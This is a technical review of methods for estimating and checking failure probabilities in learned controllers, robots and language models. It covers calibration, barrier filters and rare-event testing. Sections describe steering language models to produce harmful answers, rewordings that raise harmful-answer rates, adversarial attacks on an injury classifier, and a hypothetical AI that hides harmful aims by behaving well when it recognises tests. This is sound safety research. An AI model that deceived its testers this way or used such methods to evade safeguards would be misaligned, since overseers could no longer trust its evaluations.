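A learned predictor often starts out badly calibrated, but engineers can correct much of the error if they have enough labeled cases. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, studied predictors that work from camera images. They used a simulated racing car, a simulated cart with a balanced pole, and a small physical car known as a Donkey Car. From a series of recent images, each predictor estimates the probability that the system will be safe a given number of steps later. Safe means on the track for the racing car, within 6 degrees of upright for the pole, and in the right-hand lane for the Donkey Car. (This differs slightly from failure probability, because a car that leaves the track and returns in time counts as safe.)

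Mao and colleagues recalibrated the predictors with a second function, which converts each raw score into a probability closer to the frequency observed in held-out cases. They tried seven ways of fitting this function. Isotonic regression, which worked best for the racing car, finds the best-fitting function that never decreases, so it can change the probabilities a lot without reversing the order of any two risks.

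The table gives the expected calibration error for two of their eight designs at the longest horizon. The direct design computes a probability straight from images. The forecasting design predicts a compressed version of the future images and then estimates whether they show a safe state.

| System and horizon | Direct, before | Direct, after | Forecasting, before | Forecasting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
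| Racing car, 180 steps | 0.139 | 0.009 | 0.052 | 0.0002 |
| Cart and pole, 30 steps | 0.739 | 0.006 | 0.259 | 0.011 |
| Donkey Car, 90 steps | 0.280 | 0.075 | 0.221 | 0.146 |

Some of the initial error is expected because the designs were trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, which distorts the raw scores as it did for intrinsic fear. Recalibration removed most of the error in the two simulations but left much more on the physical car, where the eight designs had errors between 0.03 and 0.24. This may be because the car had fewer labels. People labeled more than 10,000 images by hand, while the racing simulator supplied 240,000 labeled training samples.

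The predictors often missed danger even when they were well calibrated. In yes-or-no predictions of the racing car's safety 180 steps ahead, they classified 34% to 54% of unsafe cases as safe. Recalibration can do little about this because it adjusts the predicted probabilities without adding information about which cases are dangerous.

Mao and colleagues also calculated conformal bounds on the remaining calibration error. The bounds contained 96% to 99% of the errors in the test data, against a target of 95%. They were fairly wide, averaging 9 percentage points for the racing car and 4 for the cart and pole. For the racing car, an estimated risk of 5% could mean a true risk of anywhere from 0 to 14%. The bounds apply to the average risk of a group of similar predictions, so a single prediction may be further off.

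### Temporal-difference calibration

A robot's chance of failure changes as it works, so an estimate of that chance should be accurate throughout the task. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues studied this in vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They extended the Brier score to compare the success probability predicted at each moment with the final outcome. They also proved that the predictor with the best possible score is the policy's value function, which here is the probability of eventual success given everything that has happened so far.

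This result suggests training the predictor by temporal differences, the principle behind the failure Bellman equation. This method trains each estimate on the next one, and only the last on the actual outcome. The more common approach trains every estimate directly on the final outcome.

The table compares the two approaches for an existing failure detector on tasks not in its training data. Lower Brier scores and higher AUCs are better.

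| Robot policy | Setting | Brier, final outcome | Brier, temporal difference | AUC, final outcome | AUC, temporal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Simulation | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| OpenVLA | WidowX robot arm | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| UniVLA | Simulation | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| π0-FAST | Simulation | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| π0-FAST | Franka robot arm | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
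| π0 | Simulation | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Temporal differences improved the Brier score in five of the six comparisons. In two of those five, OpenVLA and UniVLA in simulation, the ranking got worse, which suggests the gain came from calibration. On the Franka arm, half of the recorded attempts failed, and the detector trained on final outcomes had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 0.5 would get.

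Another version of the detector ranked runs best of all on new WidowX tasks, with an AUC of 0.83. But its score isn't a probability, because it can grow with the length of the run, so Francis-Meretzki and colleagues could not calculate a Brier score for it.

They also tested whether the policy's confidence in its own actions could estimate its success. Used directly, this confidence gave Brier scores between 0.22 and 0.90 on new tasks, partly because some choices don't affect the result. A robot may be unsure whether to open or close an empty gripper while it moves, but succeed either way. After temporal-difference training on the same action probabilities, the scores fell to between 0.11 and 0.23. This method is useful for commercial models whose internal states are not public.

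The calibration did not carry over to a different environment. A predictor for OpenVLA that was moved from the simulation to the WidowX arm had a Brier score of 0.41 and an AUC of 0.54. A constant estimate of 0.5 would have had a better Brier score, 0.25.

They also used the predictor to stop runs that were likely to fail, with a threshold from conformal prediction. They calibrated this threshold only on successful runs, so the guarantee limits how often the robot stops a run that would have succeeded, but not how often it misses a failure.

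### The Koopman barrier study

Kushwaha and Biron studied in detail how a well-calibrated safety margin can fail once an agent starts to learn. Their filter combines a barrier function that engineers choose by hand with a learned model of how the system moves. The model is of a type named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman. It describes each state by a long list of features, such as position, speed and many functions of them, so that the next step is approximately linear:

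next features ≈ A × present features + B × action

A and B are tables of numbers that the computer fits to recorded data. Because the formula is linear in the action, the filter can still find the closest permitted action quickly.

Kushwaha and Biron first set the filter's margin for model errors to cover 95% of the errors on held-out data from the data-collecting policy. On new runs of that policy, the margin covered 94% to 96% of errors. But on the policies produced by reinforcement learning, median coverage for the four quadrotor tasks ranged from 31% to 80%, and in the worst case coverage was 3%. Coverage was lower the more a policy's actions differed from those of the data-collecting policy.

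The cause was a lack of variation in the actions recorded for any given state. The data came from a trained policy with a small amount of random noise, so only about 3% of the variation in the actions was independent of the state. Suppose a driver always brakes at the same spot, where the road also begins to climb. It's impossible to tell from the records how much the brakes slowed the car and how much the hill did. A model that attributes all of the slowing to the hill will predict this driver's speed perfectly, but it will be wrong about anyone who brakes elsewhere.

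The quadrotor model's estimates of how the four motors affect vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%. The last error means the model had that motor pushing the quadrotor in the wrong direction. Tests on the original policy revealed none of these errors.

They compared two repairs. In the first, they collected new data with much more random variation in the actions. This reduced the errors in the motor effects to between −25% and +12%, and a filter with the new model had a median coverage of 0.88 to 0.96 on the trained quadrotor policies. The second repair kept the faulty model and recalculated the margin from a new policy's own runs. Coverage also recovered, but the margins became 5 to 13 times larger, and for the altitude limits the motors then had too little power to meet the filter's requirements reliably. Recalibration can thus accurately bound a bad model's errors, but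 the bound may be too large for a filter to use.

Even with better data, median coverage reached only 0.64 for Walker and 0.53 for HalfCheetah, two simulated running robots, probably because the model could not represent the contact between feet and ground. For these robots, the filter had to keep adjusting its margin during training. With a fixed margin, the share of steps above the speed limit rose from 2.4% to 31.9% for Walker and from zero to 72.3% for HalfCheetah.

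### Certifying the final policy

Even a margin with the promised 95% coverage would not guarantee much over a whole episode. If the errors at each step were independent, a run of 100 steps would exceed the margin at least once more than 99% of the time. An error does no harm while the agent is far from its limits, but Walker was close to its limit on 69% of steps and HalfCheetah on 99%. Kushwaha and Biron therefore tested complete episodes of the final policy instead:

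1. They froze the policy after training and fixed a list of margins, from 8 times the calibrated margin down to zero.
2. Starting with the largest margin, they ran 300 new episodes. The margin passed if at most 8 of them were unsafe.
3. They moved on to the next margin until one failed, and kept the last one that had passed.

A controller with a true risk above 5% has less than a 5% chance of passing this test. Since the procedure stops at the first failure, the chance that it ends with such a controller is also at most 5%. The proof does not assume that the model is accurate, because every margin must pass the test on episodes from the controller that uses it.

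Of 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 passed, and none of those had more than 4% unsafe episodes in 200 further episodes each. The quadrotor policies trained with the SAC algorithm passed with no margin. These agents lost some reward whenever the filter changed an action during training, and they had learned to stay away from the limits.

That penalty also helped agents learn. Without it, 4 of 10 agents learned nothing when trained to balance a pole on a cart. In one failed run, the filter had replaced more than half of the range of possible actions with the same safe action, so the agent could not learn which of them was better.

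Certification greatly reduced the running robots' reward. With the calibrated and continually adjusted margin from training, 80% of Walker's episodes contained at least one violation. Margins two to four times as large reduced this to 0.1%, but the average reward fell from 2,546 to 318, mainly because the robot moved slowly.

The certificate is valid only for a fixed policy under the test conditions, so further training invalidates it. It does not cover failures during training, and it covers only the limits for which engineers have written a barrier function. In two quadrotor tasks, the agents exceeded other limits, such as those on speed, on 6% and 13% of steps. A 5% risk per episode would be far too high if each failure were a catastrophe.

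The results replace those of an earlier version of the study, which reported a 96.8% reduction in violations on a quadrotor task. In an audit, Kushwaha and Biron found that the benchmark started many episodes outside the permitted angles without warning, and that the prescribed flight path itself exceeded the speed limit on 41% of its steps. They withdrew both the figure and the claim that the size of the margin predicts how well the filter works.

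### Comparisons on the same task

None of these studies compares a hand-designed formula, a shield and a safety critic with observed failure rates on the same task. Jiao and colleagues tested hand-designed and learned measures on the same near-crashes, but only for how well they detected the events. Mao and colleagues compared eight predictors, all learned. Kushwaha and Biron ran the same policies with either a learned or a physical model in the filter and got nearly identical results, but their filter doesn't produce a failure probability.

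There is especially little evidence on whether safety critics that filter actions during training are well calibrated. Srinivasan et al. and Bharadhwaj et al. measured how often their agents failed with the filter in place. A low failure rate could result from accurate probabilities, or from inaccurate ones that still ranked the actions well enough for the filter to work.

Researchers could make the missing comparison between estimated and true failure rates in a simulator. They would start from the same state many times, take the same action, then follow the same policy and count the failures. They would have to agree on the policy first. Otherwise a shield and a critic trained on a running robot could both be right while giving different failure probabilities for a slow first step on the ledge (0.010 and 0.37).

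## How can a failure probability too small to observe be checked?

Counting failures in a simulator only works if some failures occur. For a catastrophe, the acceptable failure probability may be so low that engineers could test for months without seeing a failure. They then need to know how strongly those tests support the claim that the probability is low enough.

If a policy fails with probability p in each independent episode, the probability that it completes n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This is at least 5% only when p is at most about 3/n. After 300 episodes without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the policy fails less than 1% of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million episodes, they need about three million episodes without a failure.

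As with Kushwaha and Biron's certificate, the result holds only for the policy tested, so engineers must restart the count after each policy update. Because risk adds up over repeated crossings, even a one-in-a-million chance of falling per crossing may be too high. To show that a robot has a 95% chance of completing a million crossings without a fall, engineers would need about 58 million test crossings with no falls.

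Testing an agent on random episodes can take more episodes than training it. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand, which took just under 300,000 episodes. The finished agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so another 300,000 random test episodes would have had a 7% chance of showing no falls. Checking such a small probability with fewer episodes requires an extra assumption.

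### Testing dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling means testing dangerous cases more often than they really occur and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose the ledge is icy in one crossing in 10,000, and the robot falls in 1% of icy crossings and never otherwise. Its failure probability is one in a million, so random testing would take about a million crossings to produce one fall. In a simulator, engineers could instead run 10,000 crossings, put ice on the ledge in half of them, and see about 50 falls. Each fall then counts for

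weight = real frequency of ice / frequency of ice in the test = 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002

and the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million.

The engineers have to know how common ice is, and that ice is the danger. Suppose loose stones also cause a fall in one dry crossing in a million, which doubles the true failure probability. In about 199 tests out of 200, the 5,000 dry crossings would include no such fall, and the estimate would stay at one in a million. In the remaining test, one fall with a weight of about 2 would raise the estimate to about 200 in a million. These errors cancel out over many tests, so the method is unbiased, but a single test will nearly always give a figure that is too low.

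### Learning from weaker agents

Often nobody knows in advance which cases are dangerous. A neural network could learn to predict them, but the fully trained humanoid fell too rarely to provide enough examples. Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which fell much more often. The predictor resembles a safety critic, but it rates an episode's starting conditions, such as the humanoid's initial pose. The researchers use it to choose tests, not to block actions.

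They show that the most efficient plan is to test each start in proportion to its normal frequency multiplied by √f, where f is its failure probability. A start that is four times as risky gets tested twice as often. The correction is

estimate = (average of √f over normal starts) × (sum of 1/√f over the failures) / (number of tests)

If the predictor overstates every risk tenfold, the error cancels, because the first factor grows by √10 and the second shrinks by √10. The predictor only has to learn which starts are riskier, so it can be trained on data from weaker agents even though they fail far more often. Other errors make the estimate noisier but leave it correct on average, as long as f is never zero where a failure is possible.

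Uesato and colleagues tested this on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car, where a failure was any collision with a wall. The table gives the number of episodes needed:

| Task | Goal | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving | Estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | Find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid | Estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

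The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. An estimate counted as successful if it was within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The savings are smaller for estimation because the tests have to cover every important kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one. They are still large, since by the 3/n rule, 15,000 random episodes without a failure would only support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 5,000.

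The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways similar to its earlier versions, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it would not work otherwise. An agent that learned a risky new gait late in training might fall from starting conditions that no earlier version found difficult. The predictor would rate those conditions as safe, so the engineers would rarely test them and the estimate would be too low.

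### Deliberately unsafe language models

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five models that their developers had trained to be safe. The table gives the share of questions that received at least one harmful answer, according to an automated judge:

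| Model | One answer, always using the likeliest next word | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling 10,000 answers per question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of each model and borrow its failures. They record the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples and add the average difference to the activations while the model writes. This makes harmful answers much more common. Each one then counts for

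weight = P(answer | original model) / P(answer | unsafe model)

If the original model would write an answer with probability one in a billion and the unsafe model would write it with probability one in a million, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The researchers can calculate these weights because a language model assigns an exact probability to any text, whereas the engineers had to know how common ice is. If the model is altered too strongly, it will produce answers that the original would hardly ever write. To avoid this, Angell and colleagues blend the two models or switch back to the original partway through an answer.

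The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, while 500 answers without a failure from the original model would only support an upper limit of 0.6%. However, ordinary sampling used 10,000 samples per question, so there is no independent check on estimates far below one in 10,000.

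Harmless-looking changes in wording could also change the probability by orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times. For one question, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. For another, Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 2 in 10,000 to 45%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer safely when another user words the question differently. The researchers used extreme value theory to predict the worst case among unseen wordings from 30% of the 7,725 reworded questions, with some success. But they split the questions at random, so versions of the same question could appear in both groups, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for new topics.

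The method needs access to the model's parameters and a judge that recognizes harmful answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) avoids the first requirement by using a second language model to turn random numbers into prompts, but the resulting probability applies to that artificial mix of prompts. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers, though they give a formula for longer interactions that multiplies the weights of all the turns. This could make the estimates very noisy. If each turn's weight were either 0.5 or 2, the total weight after 20 turns could be anything from about a millionth to about a million.

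### Searching for failures

Engineers can also look for failures directly, without analyzing the model's weights. Paul Christiano, who in 2016 proposed training an AI to do this, suggested an experiment that the AI safety organization Redwood Research later carried out. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment. The researchers trained a classifier to filter the output of a model that continued three-sentence story excerpts with one more sentence. A "catastrophe" was any continuation that described an injury to a character and got past the filter.

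They then trained the classifier on failures from three rounds of attack. First, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier missed. Next, a language model paraphrased these passages. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. With the tool, the average time to find a new failure rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 minutes for the final one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 to 44 minutes.

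Of 100,033 ordinary passages, 2,447 were injurious. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of these, and an intermediate version missed 3. All of them blocked about a quarter of the safe passages, which did little harm here because the story model could generate another passage. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling is a very inefficient way to measure the reliability of such classifiers.

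The search times depend on the attacker's skill and tools as well as on the classifier, and nobody knows how to convert them into a failure probability. Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz, later judged the results more harshly in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). A colleague had needed only about 40 minutes to construct a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the attacks. If so, a longer search time may mean that one kind of attack has stopped working, while the failures it used to find remain.

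A search can be more informative if engineers follow it with a statistical test. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, record 1,000 runs of a trained policy and use them to draw two boundaries around the safe states, one strict and one lenient. From these they calculate a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a run violates the safety constraints. A neural network then generates states that lie between the two boundaries, where safety is uncertain, and the agent trains further on scenarios that lead there. These are the bounds for two simulated tasks, balancing a pole and controlling a four-legged robot:

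| Task | Before | After more ordinary training | After training on generated scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.21 to 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.43 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Ant | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.09 to 0.18 |

The extra training helped, but it also changed the policy, so the narrower bounds apply to the new policy and don't measure the old one more precisely. They also assume that runs in deployment will resemble the recorded runs. They are nowhere near one in a million, since even 1,000 runs without a failure would only support a limit of 0.3%.

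### Failures that no search can find

All of these methods need someone to produce a failure, either in the agent itself or in a less safe version of it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that this may be impossible for the most serious failures. Suppose an AI system has harmful aims but behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. It will probably make a mistake on rare inputs, perhaps one in a trillion. A search would be unlikely to find such an input. But the system's probability of catastrophe would be much higher than that of a harmless system, which would be very unlikely to produce an elaborate harmful plan by accident. Even a very rough estimate of that probability could therefore be enough to distinguish the two systems.

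The proposal is to estimate the probability from the network's internals. For example, suppose an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. A few thousand samples are enough to measure how often each feature is active. The probability of a catastrophe is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, if the features are independent, but 1% if they are always active together. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the assumption about how the features are related.

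The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives a case where such reasoning clearly beats search. SHA-256 turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given string, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate at 1 in 2^256.

### The test on small transformers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared the two approaches on language models with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a failure when the model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) was a particular target token. They used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words, and chose 256 targets for each. The true probabilities, which they measured with about four billion samples,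 lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method to the computation needed for about 65,000 runs of the model. Within that limit, random sampling would find even the most common targets only about half the time.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. One made individual input tokens more common if they pushed the model towards the target. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could also find combinations of tokens that together had this effect. The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internals. The simpler one fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, split the final activations of each sample into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, as if they were independent. This turned tens of thousands of samples into billions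 of artificial ones.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by

loss = truth/estimate − ln(truth/estimate) − 1

which gives 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Both importance-sampling methods had lower losses than quadratic logit decomposition, which in turn beat the normal distribution. The normal distribution did barely better than giving the same answer for every target. Of the two winners, the token-by-token method was better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones.

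Search did better, but the test could hardly have supported the center's argument, which is about failures that nobody can find. Every target in the test was common enough for plain sampling to find it in four billion tries.

The ranking also depends on the scoring. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest targets, while quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate. Their method works on activations and splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that a probability of one in 100 million might become eight steps, each with a probability of one in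 ten. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could win because it tends to estimate too high. That scoring seems more relevant to catastrophes.

### Reading probabilities from the weights

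The Alignment Research Center's 2026 paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate a network's behavior without running it. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes it. Using as much computation as N random samples would take, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, where sampling is practically useless, with an error below 30%.

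These networks had random weights, however, and training creates structure that the method doesn't track. Work on trained networks is at a very early stage. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models, includes one with 432 parameters, and the center would consider matching random sampling on that model a major breakthrough. The smallest language model that Angell and colleagues tested has about a billion parameters.

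Even a perfect estimate would give only the probability that a catastrophe detector raises an alarm, and the Alignment Research Center admits that it does not know how to build a suitable detector. The detector would need a reasonable chance of catching every kind of catastrophe, and a useful system would have to be able to work while almost never setting it off. If a system can cause harm that the detector never detects, the estimated probability may be close to zero however dangerous the system is. The center replies that even a skilled deceiver might slip up and get caught once in a trillion times, and that a good enough estimate would reflect this. This helps only if harmless systems set off the detector even less often. A detector is easy to build for a robot on a ledge, because anyone can tell whether the robot has fallen, but for an AI that designs machines or writes software, somebody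 would have to recognize a catastrophe from the plans.

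## Which estimates hold up against hazards they were not built for?

A policy that never fails in a million tests may still fail on a hazard that the tests didn't include. How well an estimate holds up depends on the kind of hazard. Suppose a filter uses a map and the robot's position and speed to keep the robot back from the edge of a ledge. If someone moves the robot to another ledge, the danger is the same but in a new place. If someone paints part of the ledge, the robot should also stay off the wet paint. Nobody built the filter for that, but its variables are enough to describe the new rule. If the ledge has a crack under the surface, the robot's sensors can't detect it.

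### A familiar hazard in a new place

A hand-designed barrier based on distance works the same way around any obstacle, so it carries over to a new map with its faults unchanged. A learned barrier may be accurate only for the map it was trained on. Bhave and Khound avoided this by describing the vehicle only in relation to a single obstacle. On a new map, the filter evaluates the same network once for each obstacle, without retraining, and looks for an action that satisfies every resulting condition. They trained the network on simulated states, labeling a state unsafe if braking from it led to a collision.

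They compared this barrier with the hand-designed high-order barriers described earlier. On 24 new maps with one to four spherical obstacles, vehicles with the learned barrier started from rest 288 times each and never collided. With the looser hand-designed settings, the aircraft and the quadrotor collided in up to three runs. A harder test, already described for the hand-designed barriers, used 288 fast starts towards a nearby obstacle:

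| Vehicle | Barrier | Starts classed as safe | Collisions among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar aircraft | Learned | 70 | 0 |
| Planar aircraft | Hand-designed, α = 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Planar aircraft | Hand-designed, α = 1 | 24 | 0 |
| Planar aircraft | Hand-designed, α = 2 | 138 | 26 |
| Planar aircraft | Hand-designed, α = 4 | 235 | 84 |
| Simple vehicle | Learned | 187 | 0 |
| Simple vehicle | Hand-designed, α = 4 | 205 | 0 |

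Braking could have saved the aircraft in 148 of its 288 starts. The learned barrier classed 70 of those as safe and no others, so it was cautious but made no mistakes about the starts it accepted. No hand-designed setting did nearly as well. For the simple vehicle, the hand-designed barrier with α = 4 accepted more starts than the learned barrier and was just as safe.

The learned barrier was better at judging which starts were safe, but not at rescuing the aircraft from the others. Among the 148 starts from which braking could have prevented a collision, the aircraft collided 11 times with the learned barrier and twice with the loosest hand-designed one. The quadrotor's filter also needed a simulation to check each action before the vehicle took it. Without that check, 5 of 576 runs from rest ended in a collision. With a check that simulated 26 steps of braking, the hand-designed barrier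 with α = 1 was as safe as the learned barrier, although it classed 27 fast starts as safe, compared with 48 for the learned one.

Whether the learned barrier transferred depended on the coordinates the engineers chose. An upright aircraft rising towards an obstacle can brake only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity slow it, so at 3 m/s it needs about half a meter to stop, however powerful its motor. An aircraft descending towards an obstacle can use its thrust to brake harder. Bhave and Khound trained a second barrier on coordinates that left out the direction of the obstacle, so it couldn't distinguish the two cases. When the aircraft approached from below, it collided in 16 of the 65 runs where braking could have prevented a collision, compared with 5 for the barrier with the full coordinates. When it approached from above, the two barriers showed no clear difference.

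The coordinates and the action should together determine how the coordinates will change, a condition called closure. If two situations have the same coordinates but develop differently, a single barrier value can't be right for both. Engineers can check for missing information before training by counting independent quantities. The aircraft's state takes six numbers and the obstacle takes three (two for its center and one for its radius). Moving both together sideways or upwards changes nothing, which removes two. That leaves seven independent quantities, but the coordinates without the direction contained only six.

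The quadrotor's state has twelve dimensions. When the coordinates captured only nine of them, the barrier met its safety condition in 70% of the hovering states sampled near the edge of the safe set, compared with 99% when they captured all twelve. A filter can still work with too few coordinates if it assumes the worst about the missing dimensions, but the quadrotor's filter would then have to assume weak braking in every direction.

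All the obstacles in the study were stationary spheres of roughly the sizes used in training, so the results are evidence only about new arrangements of a known hazard. The evidence for SQRL's critic is similarly limited, because the critic transferred to harder versions of tasks it had practiced.

### Forbidden outcomes chosen at run time

Wet paint is a different problem, because it requires a new rule. Engineers can write a second formula for a hand-designed barrier. They can also add a requirement to a shield and recompute it, as long as the model includes the robot's position. A safety critic trained only on falls gives no estimate for paint.

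*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned filter that lets the user specify a new outcome to avoid by providing an image of it. The filter relies on a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a shorter list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how each action will change it. A second network learns how close the robot will come to the forbidden image if it acts as well as possible from now on. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the same quantity on a grid, whereas this network learns it from the world model's predictions. During training, the researchers picked the forbidden image at random from the recorded ones, so that the network would learn to handle any of them.

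The filter also needs a measure of how similar two latent states are. The world model's latent values were poorly suited to this, so Agrawal and colleagues trained an additional network on images labeled with positions to make similarity reflect physical distance. They then used conformal prediction to decide how similar a state must be to count as a failure.

They first tested the filter on a simulated car with 50 different forbidden places. From starts known to be safe, the filter's backup policy kept the car safe in 92% of runs. A filter trained for one fixed place achieved 91%, so the flexibility did not reduce safety here. Without the additional network, the figure fell to 84%. It fell to 50% when the filter received only that network's output, which keeps the car's position but drops its heading. As with the aircraft, this description was enough to recognize the danger but not to avoid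 it.

In a second test, a real robot arm swept small objects across a table while avoiding a region shown in a picture. Over 30 replayed sweeps, the objects were too close to the forbidden region less than 2% of the time. The researchers also trained three ordinary filters, each for a different region, and then chose a forbidden region between two of those regions. Only the adjustable filter detected the new danger.

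Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can adapt only to outcomes like those in the world model's training images. The similarity measure is even narrower because they trained it on positions. It can represent a position to avoid, but probably not a condition to avoid, such as being broken or wet. Someone also has to notice the hazard and supply a picture of it, so the method helps with hazards that become known after training, but not with those nobody has thought of.

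### Hazards the sensors do not show

A safety filter can't enforce a rule if it can't tell when the robot is about to break it. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied this with two kitchen tasks in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* In the first, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax reached 72 °C. One filter used an ordinary camera, and another also used an infrared camera, which shows temperature. In 20 trials each, the filter with infrared lifted the pan every time, while the filter with only the ordinary camera failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

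In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and it was not allowed to spill any. The camera can show a spill once it has happened, but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a risk below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that then caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor in the robot's finger did so once.

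Ordinary accuracy tests barely revealed the problem. On recorded data, both rice models correctly classified about 98% of forecasts 16 steps ahead. For the wax, Kim and colleagues found that a better test was mutual information, which measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about whether the situation is safe. By their estimate, the ordinary camera removed 22% of this uncertainty and the infrared camera removed 80%, although a simple classifier was right 87% of the time with the ordinary camera and 97% with the infrared one. Mutual information didn't reveal the problem with the rice, because a spill is easy to see once it has happened, so engineers also have to test whether the model can predict the failure in advance.

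They tried a remedy for each task. For the wax, they trained a model to predict both ordinary and infrared images from ordinary images alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model seems to have learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, but it still couldn't determine how hot the wax was, so the filter usually lifted the pan too early and at widely varying temperatures.

For the rice, they recorded 50 spills and used conformal prediction to set a threshold that should let through about 12% of them. The threshold was a predicted risk of 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. Here are the results of 50 trials with each bottle:

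| Bottle | Camera only: poured | Camera and touch: poured |
|---|---|---|
| Full (pouring is unsafe) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty (pouring is safe) | 18% | 60% |

The two filters were equally safe, but the camera-only filter achieved this by blocking nearly everything. It allowed pouring about as often from a full bottle as from an empty one, as expected if it can't distinguish them.

Both remedies required somebody to know what the camera was missing. The researchers had infrared images for training and 50 spills for calibration. If nobody suspects a hazard, nobody has a reason to install the sensor or provoke the failures. Formulas and shields have the same limitation. A formula can't use a variable that nobody measures, and even a robust shield depends on its states capturing everything relevant to safety.

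### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

Engineers who can't list every hazard can still record where the agent has been and treat everything else as dangerous. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, trained barriers this way on recorded safe and unsafe runs. For each safe state in the records, they sampled random actions, predicted the resulting states, and lowered the barrier's value there. The conservative safety critic applies a similar idea to actions instead of states.

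In a navigation task based on camera images, an ordinary learned barrier allowed collisions in 14% of episodes and the conservative one in 1.3%. The agents also reached their goal more often with the conservative barrier, in 79% of episodes compared with 60%. Without a filter, they reached it in 95% but collided in 29%. (That last pair of figures covers two of the three controllers tested.)

In Tabbara and Sibai's tests, an ordinary learned barrier used as a filter made a simulated swimming robot less safe. The robot had to stay below a speed limit, and they measured violations as a cost, with anything below 1 counting as safe. The average cost over five controllers was 1.49 without a filter, 2.34 with the ordinary barrier and 0.59 with a conservative one. A likely reason for the increase is that a filter changes which states the robot visits and can steer it into states where the filter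 is unreliable. The conservative barrier lowered the average reward only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.30, but it has no formal guarantee, and one of the five controllers still had a cost of 1.40.

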